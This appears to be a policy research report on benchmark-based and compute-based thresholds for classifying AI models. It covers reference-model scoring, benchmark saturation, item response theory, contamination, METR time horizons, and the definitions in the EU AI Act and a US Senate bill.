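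The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They also think their collection is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. A model that was excellent at those but poor at social tasks might look more general than it is.

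### GPT-4o as the dividing line

The remaining method is to name a reference model. The best-model rule in the earlier example did this implicitly, using whichever model was best at the time. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) lets the regulator choose one. It was also written for the Joint Research Centre, to help identify the most advanced general-purpose models under the AI Act. Its cutoff separates stronger general models from weaker ones, but the method could also separate general models from narrow ones if the tests covered enough kinds of task.

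The first step is to choose benchmarks that are widely accepted, measure general abilities and add variety to the set. They should also be public and take no more than roughly $1,000 and three days of one person's work to run. A benchmark is too saturated to use if the top three models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks and use four in their worked example: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and HumanEval (coding).

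They then combine the scores using principal component analysis. This is a statistical method that looks for the weighted sum that best captures how models differ. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the first component works as a measure of general ability. Using 33 models, Hobbhahn and colleagues found that it explained 69% of the variation in standardised scores. It also supplies a weight for each test. To score a model, the regulator multiplies each result by its weight, as here for GPT-4o:

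| Test | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The last column adds up to 6.23. Subtracting a constant of 5.25 gives 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights, and this becomes the threshold.

| Model | Score | Result with GPT-4o as reference |
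|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.11 | Above |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | Above |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | Above |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | At the line |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | Below |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.66 | Below |

With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models reach the line. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice for illustration and say that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. With o1-preview, the closest model to o1 in their table, only two models would have qualified.

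The complicated statistics make much less difference. The method standardised the tests and then gave them nearly equal weight, from 23% to 26% each. An ordinary average of the four scores puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplified version, which a court or a small company would find much easier to follow.

A few test questions can change the verdict for a model near the line. Mistral Large misses it by 0.05, and could reach it by gaining 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, which is about three more correct answers out of 198. It could also make up the difference on any other test, because a high score in one subject compensates for a low score in another. So, as with Epoch's index, reaching the line doesn't show that a model is competent at each kind of task.

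### How much does this depend on the other 32 models?

The other models help to determine the weights, but they have little effect on the ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues removed ten of the 33 models at random, recalculated and found almost the same order, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.99 (where 1 means an identical order). Even with only three models left to determine the weights, tau was 0.81. Zhang and Hardt found that win-rate rankings were much less stable, though their test was different and looked for the worst case.

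Once the regulator has set the weights, the other models no longer affect whether a model qualifies. A model qualifies if its weighted gains over GPT-4o on some tests are at least as large as its weighted losses on the others. This works like a pass mark as long as the weights, questions and reference model stay the same.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and they accept that some models would fall below the threshold as it rises. This suits their aim of following the leading models, but it wouldn't suit a cap on capability. Whether the regulator could keep the same reference model permanently is a separate question.

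The quality of the test runs also affects the scores. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, but it came third from last because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B, an old and much smaller model, is listed at 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly ahead of o1-preview. That figure is probably one of the few that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated statistically because the result was missing. They describe the table as a proof of concept with many known failures.

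An error in testing the reference model changes the cutoff for every model, so it can misclassify many models instead of just one. If GPT-4o had run out of space as often as DeepSeek-R1, nearly every model in the table would have counted as highly capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose detailed instructions for running each test, and a regulator should be especially careful to follow them when testing the reference model.

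### Do AI models form a population?

Human percentiles make sense because the human population is large and changes slowly. Burden argues that AI models have no comparable population. Training a leading model is very expensive, so only a few exist at each scale, and developers soon move on to larger ones. Researchers also don't know which models to count as one population. Training the same design twice on the same data might or might not produce similar systems, and it's unclear whether a fine-tuned copy should count as a new member. Without a stable population, a score based on how far a model is from the norm has no fixed meaning.

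Burden extends the argument to question difficulty. Test designers usually call a question hard if few people in a population can answer it. If the test-takers are AI models, a question could be hard one year and easy the next, even with the same wording. He concludes that AI evaluation should move towards criterion-referenced measures, but admits that these require a much better understanding of the ability being measured.

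Many more models exist now than when Burden wrote in 2024. Epoch's index covered 198 of them in June 2026. But they don't give regulators a random sample, because many are different sizes or versions of the same few companies' models. Suppose a model beats six of its ten rivals. If one company then releases five small variants that the model also beats, the model beats 11 of 15 rivals and its percentile rises from 60 to 73.

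The argument is decisive against win rates and percentiles among models, because these only describe how a model compares with a particular population. It is weaker against fitted indices, which need enough overlapping results to compare old and new tests but don't need a representative sample of models. A fitted index becomes less reliable if different tasks are hard for new models than for old ones, because a benchmark then no longer has one difficulty for all of them. The different strengths of Claude and Gemini models show that this already happens to some extent.

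Burden's argument is weakest against a named reference model. GPT-4o's answers to a set of questions describe one system, so new models don't make them less certain. But the regulator needs a reason for choosing that model. Evidence that models at GPT-4o's level can do something the rule is meant to control would be a stronger reason than "better than most models", which depends on the missing population.

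### What relative scores are good for

The strongest practical argument for scoring models against each other is its low cost. Ho and colleagues used existing results, and their program runs in seconds. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose tests that developers mostly run anyway. Estimating a human median takes hundreds of people for each task, and estimating a high percentile takes thousands. Elo-type ratings fall in between because someone has to supply the judgments, though using an AI judge makes them much cheaper.

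Scoring models against each other doesn't require anyone to recruit skilled adults, supervise them or keep them away from chatbots. It also works on tasks that no person can do, where a human percentile would put every successful model at the top. It works even when nobody knows what an adequate answer looks like, because a judge who can't say whether an essay deserves 70% or 80% may still have a firm opinion about which of two essays is better.

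Comparisons are also fairly robust to faulty questions. If an answer key has random errors, every model loses marks and a pass mark can become unreachable, but the order of the models should stay much the same. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite research finding that rankings of machine-learning systems tend to carry over from one benchmark to another, even when the scores don't.

These advantages help a regulator decide which models to examine first, but not whether any of them is competent. To judge competence, the regulator still has to compare the model at the cutoff with people or a stated standard. If the cutoff moves with every new release, someone has to repeat that comparison each time.

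## What happens to each kind of score when a test saturates?

In year 3 of the running example, five new AI models take the 400-question test and score 95%, 94.5%, 94%, 93.5% and 93%. Only eight questions separate the highest score from the lowest, so nobody can say with much confidence which model is the most capable. But all five score far above the 80% pass mark, so a regulator who only wants to know whether they pass can still use the test.

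### How close is too close?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to tell apart reliably and near the highest score the test allows. If the scores bunch together well below that maximum, the paper calls it stagnation, because scores may spread out again as models improve. Faulty questions can also cause a plateau, as when the coding test SWE-bench Verified rejected working solutions.

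Akhtar and colleagues don't consider a test saturated just because models match people, though some researchers do. If people average 70% on a test and the leading models score 75%, 82% and 90%, every model is above the human average, but the test still separates them easily.

To measure saturation, they compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

standard error = √((*s*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>5</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>5</sub>)) ÷ *m*)

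*R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) ÷ standard error

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> are the two scores, and *m* is an "effective" number of questions, which Akhtar and colleagues set at the square root of the actual number. They use the square root because tests range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and they didn't want size to dominate the results. The index is 1 when the five models tie and close to 0 when the gap is several times its standard error. They call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

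For the year 3 models, *m* is √400, or 20. The standard error is 7.5 percentage points and the gap is 2 points, so *R* is 0.27 and the index is 0.93, which is very high.

If *m* were the full 400 questions, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the index would be 0.24, which counts as low. The 2-point gap would still not be statistically significant, because significance would require about 3.3 points. Akhtar and colleagues found that using the full number of questions kept the 60 tests they studied in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing tests than for deciding whether one has passed a threshold.

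The formula also treats the two models' mistakes as unrelated, even though both models answered the same questions. Suppose the best model's 20 mistakes were all among the fifth model's 28. The best model would then have been right on all eight questions where the two differed, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. So a regulator who has the individual answers can sometimes rank models that the index treats as indistinguishable.

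### Sixty tests and their leaders

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 widely used text-based tests. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, and very high on 14. They describe five tests in detail:

| Test | Gap between first and fifth | Index |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 points | 0.99 |
| Math-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 | 0.55 |
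| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The top two rows look similar because the index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, but the leading models scored 98% to 99% on Math-500 and only about 79% on LiveBench. LiveBench met the paper's definition of stagnation.

With a pass mark of 80%, all of Math-500's leaders would pass easily, but LiveBench's leaders would all be within a point or two of the mark, so a few lucky answers could decide whether each one passes. With a pass mark of 50%, a regulator could use either test with confidence.

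The best predictors of saturation were a test's age and number of questions. About 43% of the tests less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference isn't statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues considered all the tests' properties together.

The effect of test size is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and a lower index. If the year 3 models had earned the same scores on 6,400 questions, the index would have been 0.75 instead of 0.93. The lower index also reflects a real improvement, since a longer test separates close competitors better.

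Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping test questions private gave no measurable protection against saturation. This evidence is thin, because only four of the 60 tests were private. Even if the true saturation rate were 25% for private tests and 50% for public ones, there would be about a one-in-four chance of finding at least two of the four private tests saturated. Tests written by experts did seem to last longer than others of a similar age.

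### Which cutoffs survive?

The fifth model in year 3 answered 372 questions correctly, and the pass mark is 320. Its score of 93% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which puts it roughly ten standard errors above the pass mark. The median skilled adult scored 70% and the 90th percentile was 85%, so all five models also scored well above both.

The 99th percentile of skilled adults, however, was 94%, or 376 correct answers out of 400. The third model scored exactly that, the fourth fell two questions short, and the fifth fell four short. With a different 400 questions, any of the five models could have landed on the other side of this cutoff.

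A rule that restricted only the top three models would have the same problem, since two questions separate the third from the fourth. When a test saturates, any cutoff that falls among the bunched models gives unreliable verdicts, whether it was based on people's scores, a panel's judgment or a ranking. Rankings are affected most because their cutoffs always fall between models.

### Why easy questions can't rank strong models

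Item response theory explains this pattern. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) sets out the simplest version, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Epoch AI's index uses the same curve for whole tests, but here the slope is set to 1.

A tester learns little from a question that a model is almost certain to get right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) measures how much the tester learns using Fisher information, a standard measure that is highest when the question's difficulty is close to the model's ability. With a slope of 1, it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The standard error of the model's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions.

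Suppose a regulator has 100 questions whose difficulty is exactly at the cutoff:

| Model's ability above the cutoff | Expected score | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.23 |

At the cutoff, each question provides 0.25 units of information, so 100 questions provide 25 and the standard error is 1/√25, or 0.2. Four units above the cutoff on the ability scale, the 100 questions together provide less than 2 units of information, and the standard error rises to about 0.75. The regulator then has only a rough estimate of the model's ability, but that estimate is still more than five standard errors above the cutoff.

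In the last two rows, one model is one unit more capable than the other. Near the cutoff, that difference would mean 23 more correct answers. Here it means about one more, and the standard error of the difference between their abilities is 1.4 units. The regulator can be confident that both models are competent but can't tell which is better.

If a model answers all 100 questions correctly, item response theory gives no finite estimate of its ability, because a higher ability would always fit the result better. The regulator can still calculate a lower limit, since a model less than about 3.5 units above the cutoff would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score.

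### Harder questions can make a cutoff less reliable

Test designers usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions, which is right if they want to rank the best models. But it could leave a regulator with a fixed cutoff with a worse test. If the 100 new questions are four units harder than the cutoff, a model that just meets the cutoff will get about two right, and the standard error there will be 0.75, compared with 0.2 for 100 questions at the right difficulty. Matching that precision would take about 1,400 of the harder questions.

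A regulator could keep the old questions for the cutoff and use a separate, harder test to track the strongest models. It would need to replace the old questions if they leaked, but not just because every new model passed them.

The regulator has to know how hard the replacement questions are. Estimating a question's difficulty from test-takers of known ability uses the same mathematics as estimating a test-taker's ability from questions of known difficulty. If 100 test-takers are all at the question's level, the standard error of its difficulty is 0.2. If they are all four units above it, the standard error is 0.75, because nearly everyone gets the question right. The latest models are therefore poorly suited to calibrating questions near an old cutoff, and people or older models would be better.

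*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that calibrating questions on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than calibrating them on large samples of people. To learn more from each model, it also suggests recording how much probability the model gives to the correct option on a multiple-choice question, which testers can often do. Two models may both choose the right answer, one with 60% probability and the other with 99%. That difference could help rank models near the ceiling, although many published records show only whether the answer was right.

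### Two ceilings for human percentiles

A human percentile can stop being useful when a test is too easy for people. Suppose 30% of skilled adults get full marks, and so does an AI model. The model beats 70% of them and ties with the rest. It is at the 70th percentile if ties don't count, the 85th if each tie counts as half, and the 100th if ties count in full. Whether it passes a cutoff at the 90th percentile therefore depends entirely on how ties are counted.

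A cutoff at the skilled adults' median would still work on this test, because most of them make at least one mistake. It would stop working only if more than half of them got full marks.

Once a model beats everyone in the human sample, a better model can't get a higher percentile, however hard the questions are. The strongest chess engines all beat every human player, so they all belong in the top human band, even though some of them easily beat others. Matches between engines would show these differences.

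This second ceiling doesn't affect a generality cutoff within the human range. A regulator who only needs to know whether a chess engine beats the median player can ignore how far it is above the world champion. Setting stricter rules for more extreme superhuman ability would require another scale.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the human level

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a system works out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best entry in its 2025 contest solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. The best commercial model it had verified, Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle.

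These scores were low, but the puzzles were very informative about the models. A puzzle that a model has a 37.6% chance of solving provides about 12 times as much information as one it has a 98% chance of solving.

The 100% credited to humans on ARC-AGI-2 is a group result, so AI systems could overtake the typical person well before they reached the test's ceiling. A cutoff based on the typical person would be much lower than 100%, and a regulator could apply it long before the test saturated. ARC Prize has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3, where the leading models initially scored almost zero.

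### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes it as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch published two as samples and tested models on the other 48.

| Model | Score | Version of Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
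| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

GPT-5 Pro set a Tier 4 record in 2025 by solving one more problem than the next model, but Epoch said the lead wasn't statistically significant. Tier 4 had too few problems to separate the leaders, even though it was far from saturated. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, including four that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

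The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 12 problems in June and removed seven. These changes may account for part of the jump from 38% to 75%. But The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% as recently as early 2026. Three months later, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

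Suppose a regulator had set a pass mark of 50% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored 12 points below it, with a standard error of 7 points, so it would probably have failed. Fable 5 and Astra are both far above the mark. Pass-or-fail verdicts on the leading models were least certain while the test still measured progress well, and they became much clearer as it saturated.

A near-perfect score on Tier 4 doesn't mean a model can do everything mathematicians do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. Astra solved two (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

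The new test leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but it would be a poor choice for a human-referenced cutoff. Nobody had solved these problems when Adamczewski and Bloom chose them, so the human median and 99th percentile were both zero. A model would rank above every human on this test if it solved one problem, but it might already be a better mathematician than most professionals without solving any.

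### When a high score shows no competence

A model can also score well because its training data included the test questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination. The discussion so far assumes this hasn't happened. Akhtar and colleagues cite a study by Balloccu and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. They also cite a demonstration that training a model directly on a test produces nearly perfect scores.

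Model B in the running example can answer 72% of the questions, so it should miss the 80% pass mark. If it has memorised the answers to 115 of the 400 questions and gets 72% of the other 285 right, it will score 80% and pass. If it has memorised 329 answers, it will score 95% and tie with the best model of year 3.

Saturation makes an inflated score harder to notice. A score of 95% would have looked suspicious in year 1, when the next best model had 82%, but it looks normal in year 3, when the test is saturated.

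Switching to a human percentile doesn't correct for a model having seen the answers, because the people in the sample hadn't seen them. Keeping the questions secret gives a regulator much better grounds for believing a high score, though scores may still bunch near the ceiling.

FrontierMath shows how testers can check for contamination and how little a small test may reveal. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to many of its problems, while Epoch keeps the rest to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups:

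| | Problems with solutions OpenAI has | Problems held out by Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

On Tiers 1 to 3, the difference is in the direction that contamination would cause, but on Tier 4 the model did much better on the problems that Epoch had held out. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. If a 30-point gap can be due to chance on 48 problems, quite serious contamination could also go undetected.

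Fable 5's score of 88% is better evidence that Tier 4's high scores are real, because its developer, Anthropic, doesn't have OpenAI's access.

### Running out of long tasks

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, using a curve like the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. Such a test saturates when models can do most of the longest tasks.

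The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, so that the model's ability falls between them. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task collection, partly by raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded collection as "now nearly saturated".

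The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 show what that meant in practice. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) compared several ways of analysing the same results:

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leaving out the tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes counterintuitively lowers its score. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the fitted curve has to be shallow to allow for this. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. With enough long tasks, METR wouldn't have to rely so heavily on the shape of the curve.

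The third row could suggest contamination, since Opus 4.6 did especially well on published tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, and METR suspects the difference mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Understanding AI gives the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours. If a law applied to models with a time horizon of at least one hour, we could still be confident that it covered Opus 4.6, because even the bottom of that range is five times the cutoff. The model would meet an eight-hour cutoff by METR's usual method, but not if the published tasks were excluded. METR could not test a 40-hour cutoff, because none of its roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours.

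In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Shorter cutoffs remain testable, but some depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the data METR was using in 2025. If a model succeeds on about half of 14 tasks, its success rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The post adds that the tasks' topics are public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without meaning to.

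METR's method is also hard to use with a cutoff that requires near-perfect reliability, even on short tasks. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. A model with exactly a 99% success rate would fail only three of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

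## What reference do existing laws and proposals use?

The European Union's AI Act and the best-known proposals to restrict superintelligence all describe a level of competence without naming a test or a score.

| Text | Operative words | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | "significant generality", performing tasks "competently" | Nothing stated |
| AI Act, high-impact capabilities | Matching or exceeding "the most advanced" models | Other AI models |
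| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" | People, without saying which |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Outperforming "all humans" | Every person |
| *Keep the Future Human* | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Human experts |

Where these laws and proposals set a number, it is usually for the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

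### "Competently", compared with what?

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* requires a general-purpose AI model to show "significant generality" and to perform many tasks "competently". The definition doesn't compare the model with people or other models, so it reads like a criterion-referenced rule that doesn't specify a pass mark.

The drafters partly filled the gap with Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. It treats a model as general and competent if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and has learned from a large amount of data. This uses size instead of ability as the test, and leaves "a large amount" undefined.

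The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for these models, thought it unfeasible to list the tasks a general model must be able to do, and it wanted a criterion that small companies could check easily.

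Training computation depends on both the size of the model and the amount of training data. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with a billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

This makes "competently" easy to satisfy. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so it would have met the criterion even though it got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

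The threshold also depends on a reference group of models. The Commission's AI Office first proposed 10^22 FLOP in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), because that was typical for models with a billion parameters. But academics and non-profits had trained several of the example models purely for research, so the Commission dropped them as unrepresentative and raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4's bar exam percentile similarly changed when Martínez compared it with different candidates.

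### The exceptions bring the question back

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model above the threshold can be too narrow or incompetent to count as general-purpose, and that a model below it can qualify. In these exceptional cases, the company and the Commission still have to decide what "competently" means.

Most of the examples in the guidelines avoid this problem because they depend on how many tasks a model can do. A model that only transcribes speech meets the criterion if it generates text and was trained with 10^24 FLOP, but the Commission would still treat it as narrow. The exception is a sound-effects model that can also produce speech, which the Commission describes as poor, for instance because the content doesn't stay consistent through a short conversation. Holding a short, consistent conversation is the closest thing to a pass mark in these examples.

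The AI Office's draft guidelines included a test that used other models as the reference. In the draft's example, a speech model should count as general-purpose because benchmarks showed it could do a similar range of tasks about as well as general-purpose text models. The final guidelines treat speech as a form of language and drop this example. They also drop an example in which a model trained only on code was probably narrow. Since they count code as text, it's less clear how the Commission would now classify such a model.

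The AI Office said in the draft that benchmarks were "still too immature" to classify models reliably. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a response in the German parliament's lobby register, gave more specific reasons: benchmarks saturate, new ones keep replacing them, and there is no standard way to use them. It supported using computation for now but wanted a capability-based alternative. In a footnote to the final guidelines, the Commission left open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

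In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre released six expert studies to inform this work, including the framework that scores models on four abilities. At the framework's suggested cutoff of 4.0, Llama 3.1 405B was classified as narrow. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, 380 times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. Replacing the compute threshold with a capability test could therefore change the status of very large models, as well as a few unusual models near the threshold.

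### Keeping up with "the most advanced" models

The AI Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced" general-purpose models.

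This cutoff separates stronger general models from weaker ones, so it isn't a generality cutoff, but it shows what happens when legislators write a model-referenced standard into law. Suppose the three models in the running example, which scored 60%, 72% and 82%, were the only ones that existed. Only the model with 82% would qualify if "the most advanced" means the single best model, but 72% might be enough if it means the best two.

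An enforcer would also have to decide which capabilities to compare. Claude models tend to be stronger at coding and Gemini models at tasks with images, so a new model could match the leading models at one but not the other. It's unclear, too, whether "recorded" includes a company's private results from an unreleased model. The reference-model proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues would settle most of this by naming one model and a set of tests.

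In its guidelines, the European Commission rejects a fixed level of required capability and expects the level to change as models improve and risks evolve. It has also said, in its published answers to questions about the Act, that the models in this class may change as society adapts to increasingly advanced AI.

The adaptation argument works for some risks. Once companies can use a newer model to find and fix flaws in their software, an older model may be less useful to hackers. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one doesn't become safer when a stronger model comes out.

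According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the drafters created the class mainly because systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. This explains why they wanted to regulate very capable models, but not why the threshold should rise as the best models improve. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. If this is taken literally, a danger that was systemic when only the leading models posed it could stop being systemic once many models did.

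When a developer argues that its model isn't among the most advanced, the Commission compares it with other models at the time of notification. The guidelines don't describe any automatic release for a model that others later overtake.

### How the compute presumption works

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it.

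Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* explains that developers plan and allocate computing resources before training, so they can usually tell whether a model will exceed the compute threshold before it is finished. A benchmark can't show this in advance because it needs a model to test.

Although computation triggers the duties, a developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, based on actual or predicted benchmark results. The developer carries the burden of proof, and the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe enough to leave the class.

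Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, so that they "reflect the state of the art". It can do this through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, and can add benchmarks the same way. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but doesn't specify whether the thresholds should go up or down.

These reasons can justify opposite changes to the threshold. If better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with a third of the computation, a regulator who wants to keep covering it should lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who only wants to cover the leaders should raise the threshold if cheaper computation lets dozens of companies exceed 10^25. The phrase "state of the art" and the definition of high-impact capabilities both fit the second aim better.

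### A count of tasks without a bar

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission must consider. One is the model's results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including "the number of tasks without additional training" and how well the model can learn new tasks.

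This resembles a generality cutoff, since it concerns how many different things a model can do. But the annex doesn't specify how well a model must do a task for it to count, how finely to divide the tasks, or how many are enough. Another criterion refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of input and output, so the reference is again other models.

The only number in the annex is a threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The law presumes that a model available to at least that many has a high impact on the EU market. The number of users is much easier to verify than competence, but a popular model can be less capable than an unpopular one.

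### Has the EU adopted a benchmark?

As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a benchmark-based threshold for either class. The text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026 still has the 10^25 FLOP presumption and no named test. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists Commission guidelines up to July 2026, and the latest ones on general-purpose models are from July 2025.

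An internal Commission note from February made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it hadn't committed to doing so.

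The choice of reference now has practical consequences. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer facing a fine could challenge the classification in court, where the guidelines wouldn't bind the judges. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of "competently" or "the most advanced".

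### Human performance in a US bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics, all of which a system must have or be easy to modify to have:

- It can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
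- It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The definition doesn't specify which humans to compare against. If they are typical skilled adults, the performance bar is roughly Level 2, "Competent AGI", in the Levels of AGI proposal. If they are the best people in each field, the bar is close to Level 5, which Morris and colleagues call superintelligence.

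"Most domains or tasks" could also give different results depending on whether domains or tasks are counted. Suppose a test has 20 coding tasks, five legal tasks and five medical tasks. A system that matches people on all the coding tasks but no others succeeds at two-thirds of the tasks, but in only one of the three domains. An enforcer would need a list of tasks as well as a human sample.

The bill can leave this definition vague because no developer's duties depend on it. The duties apply to developers of "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

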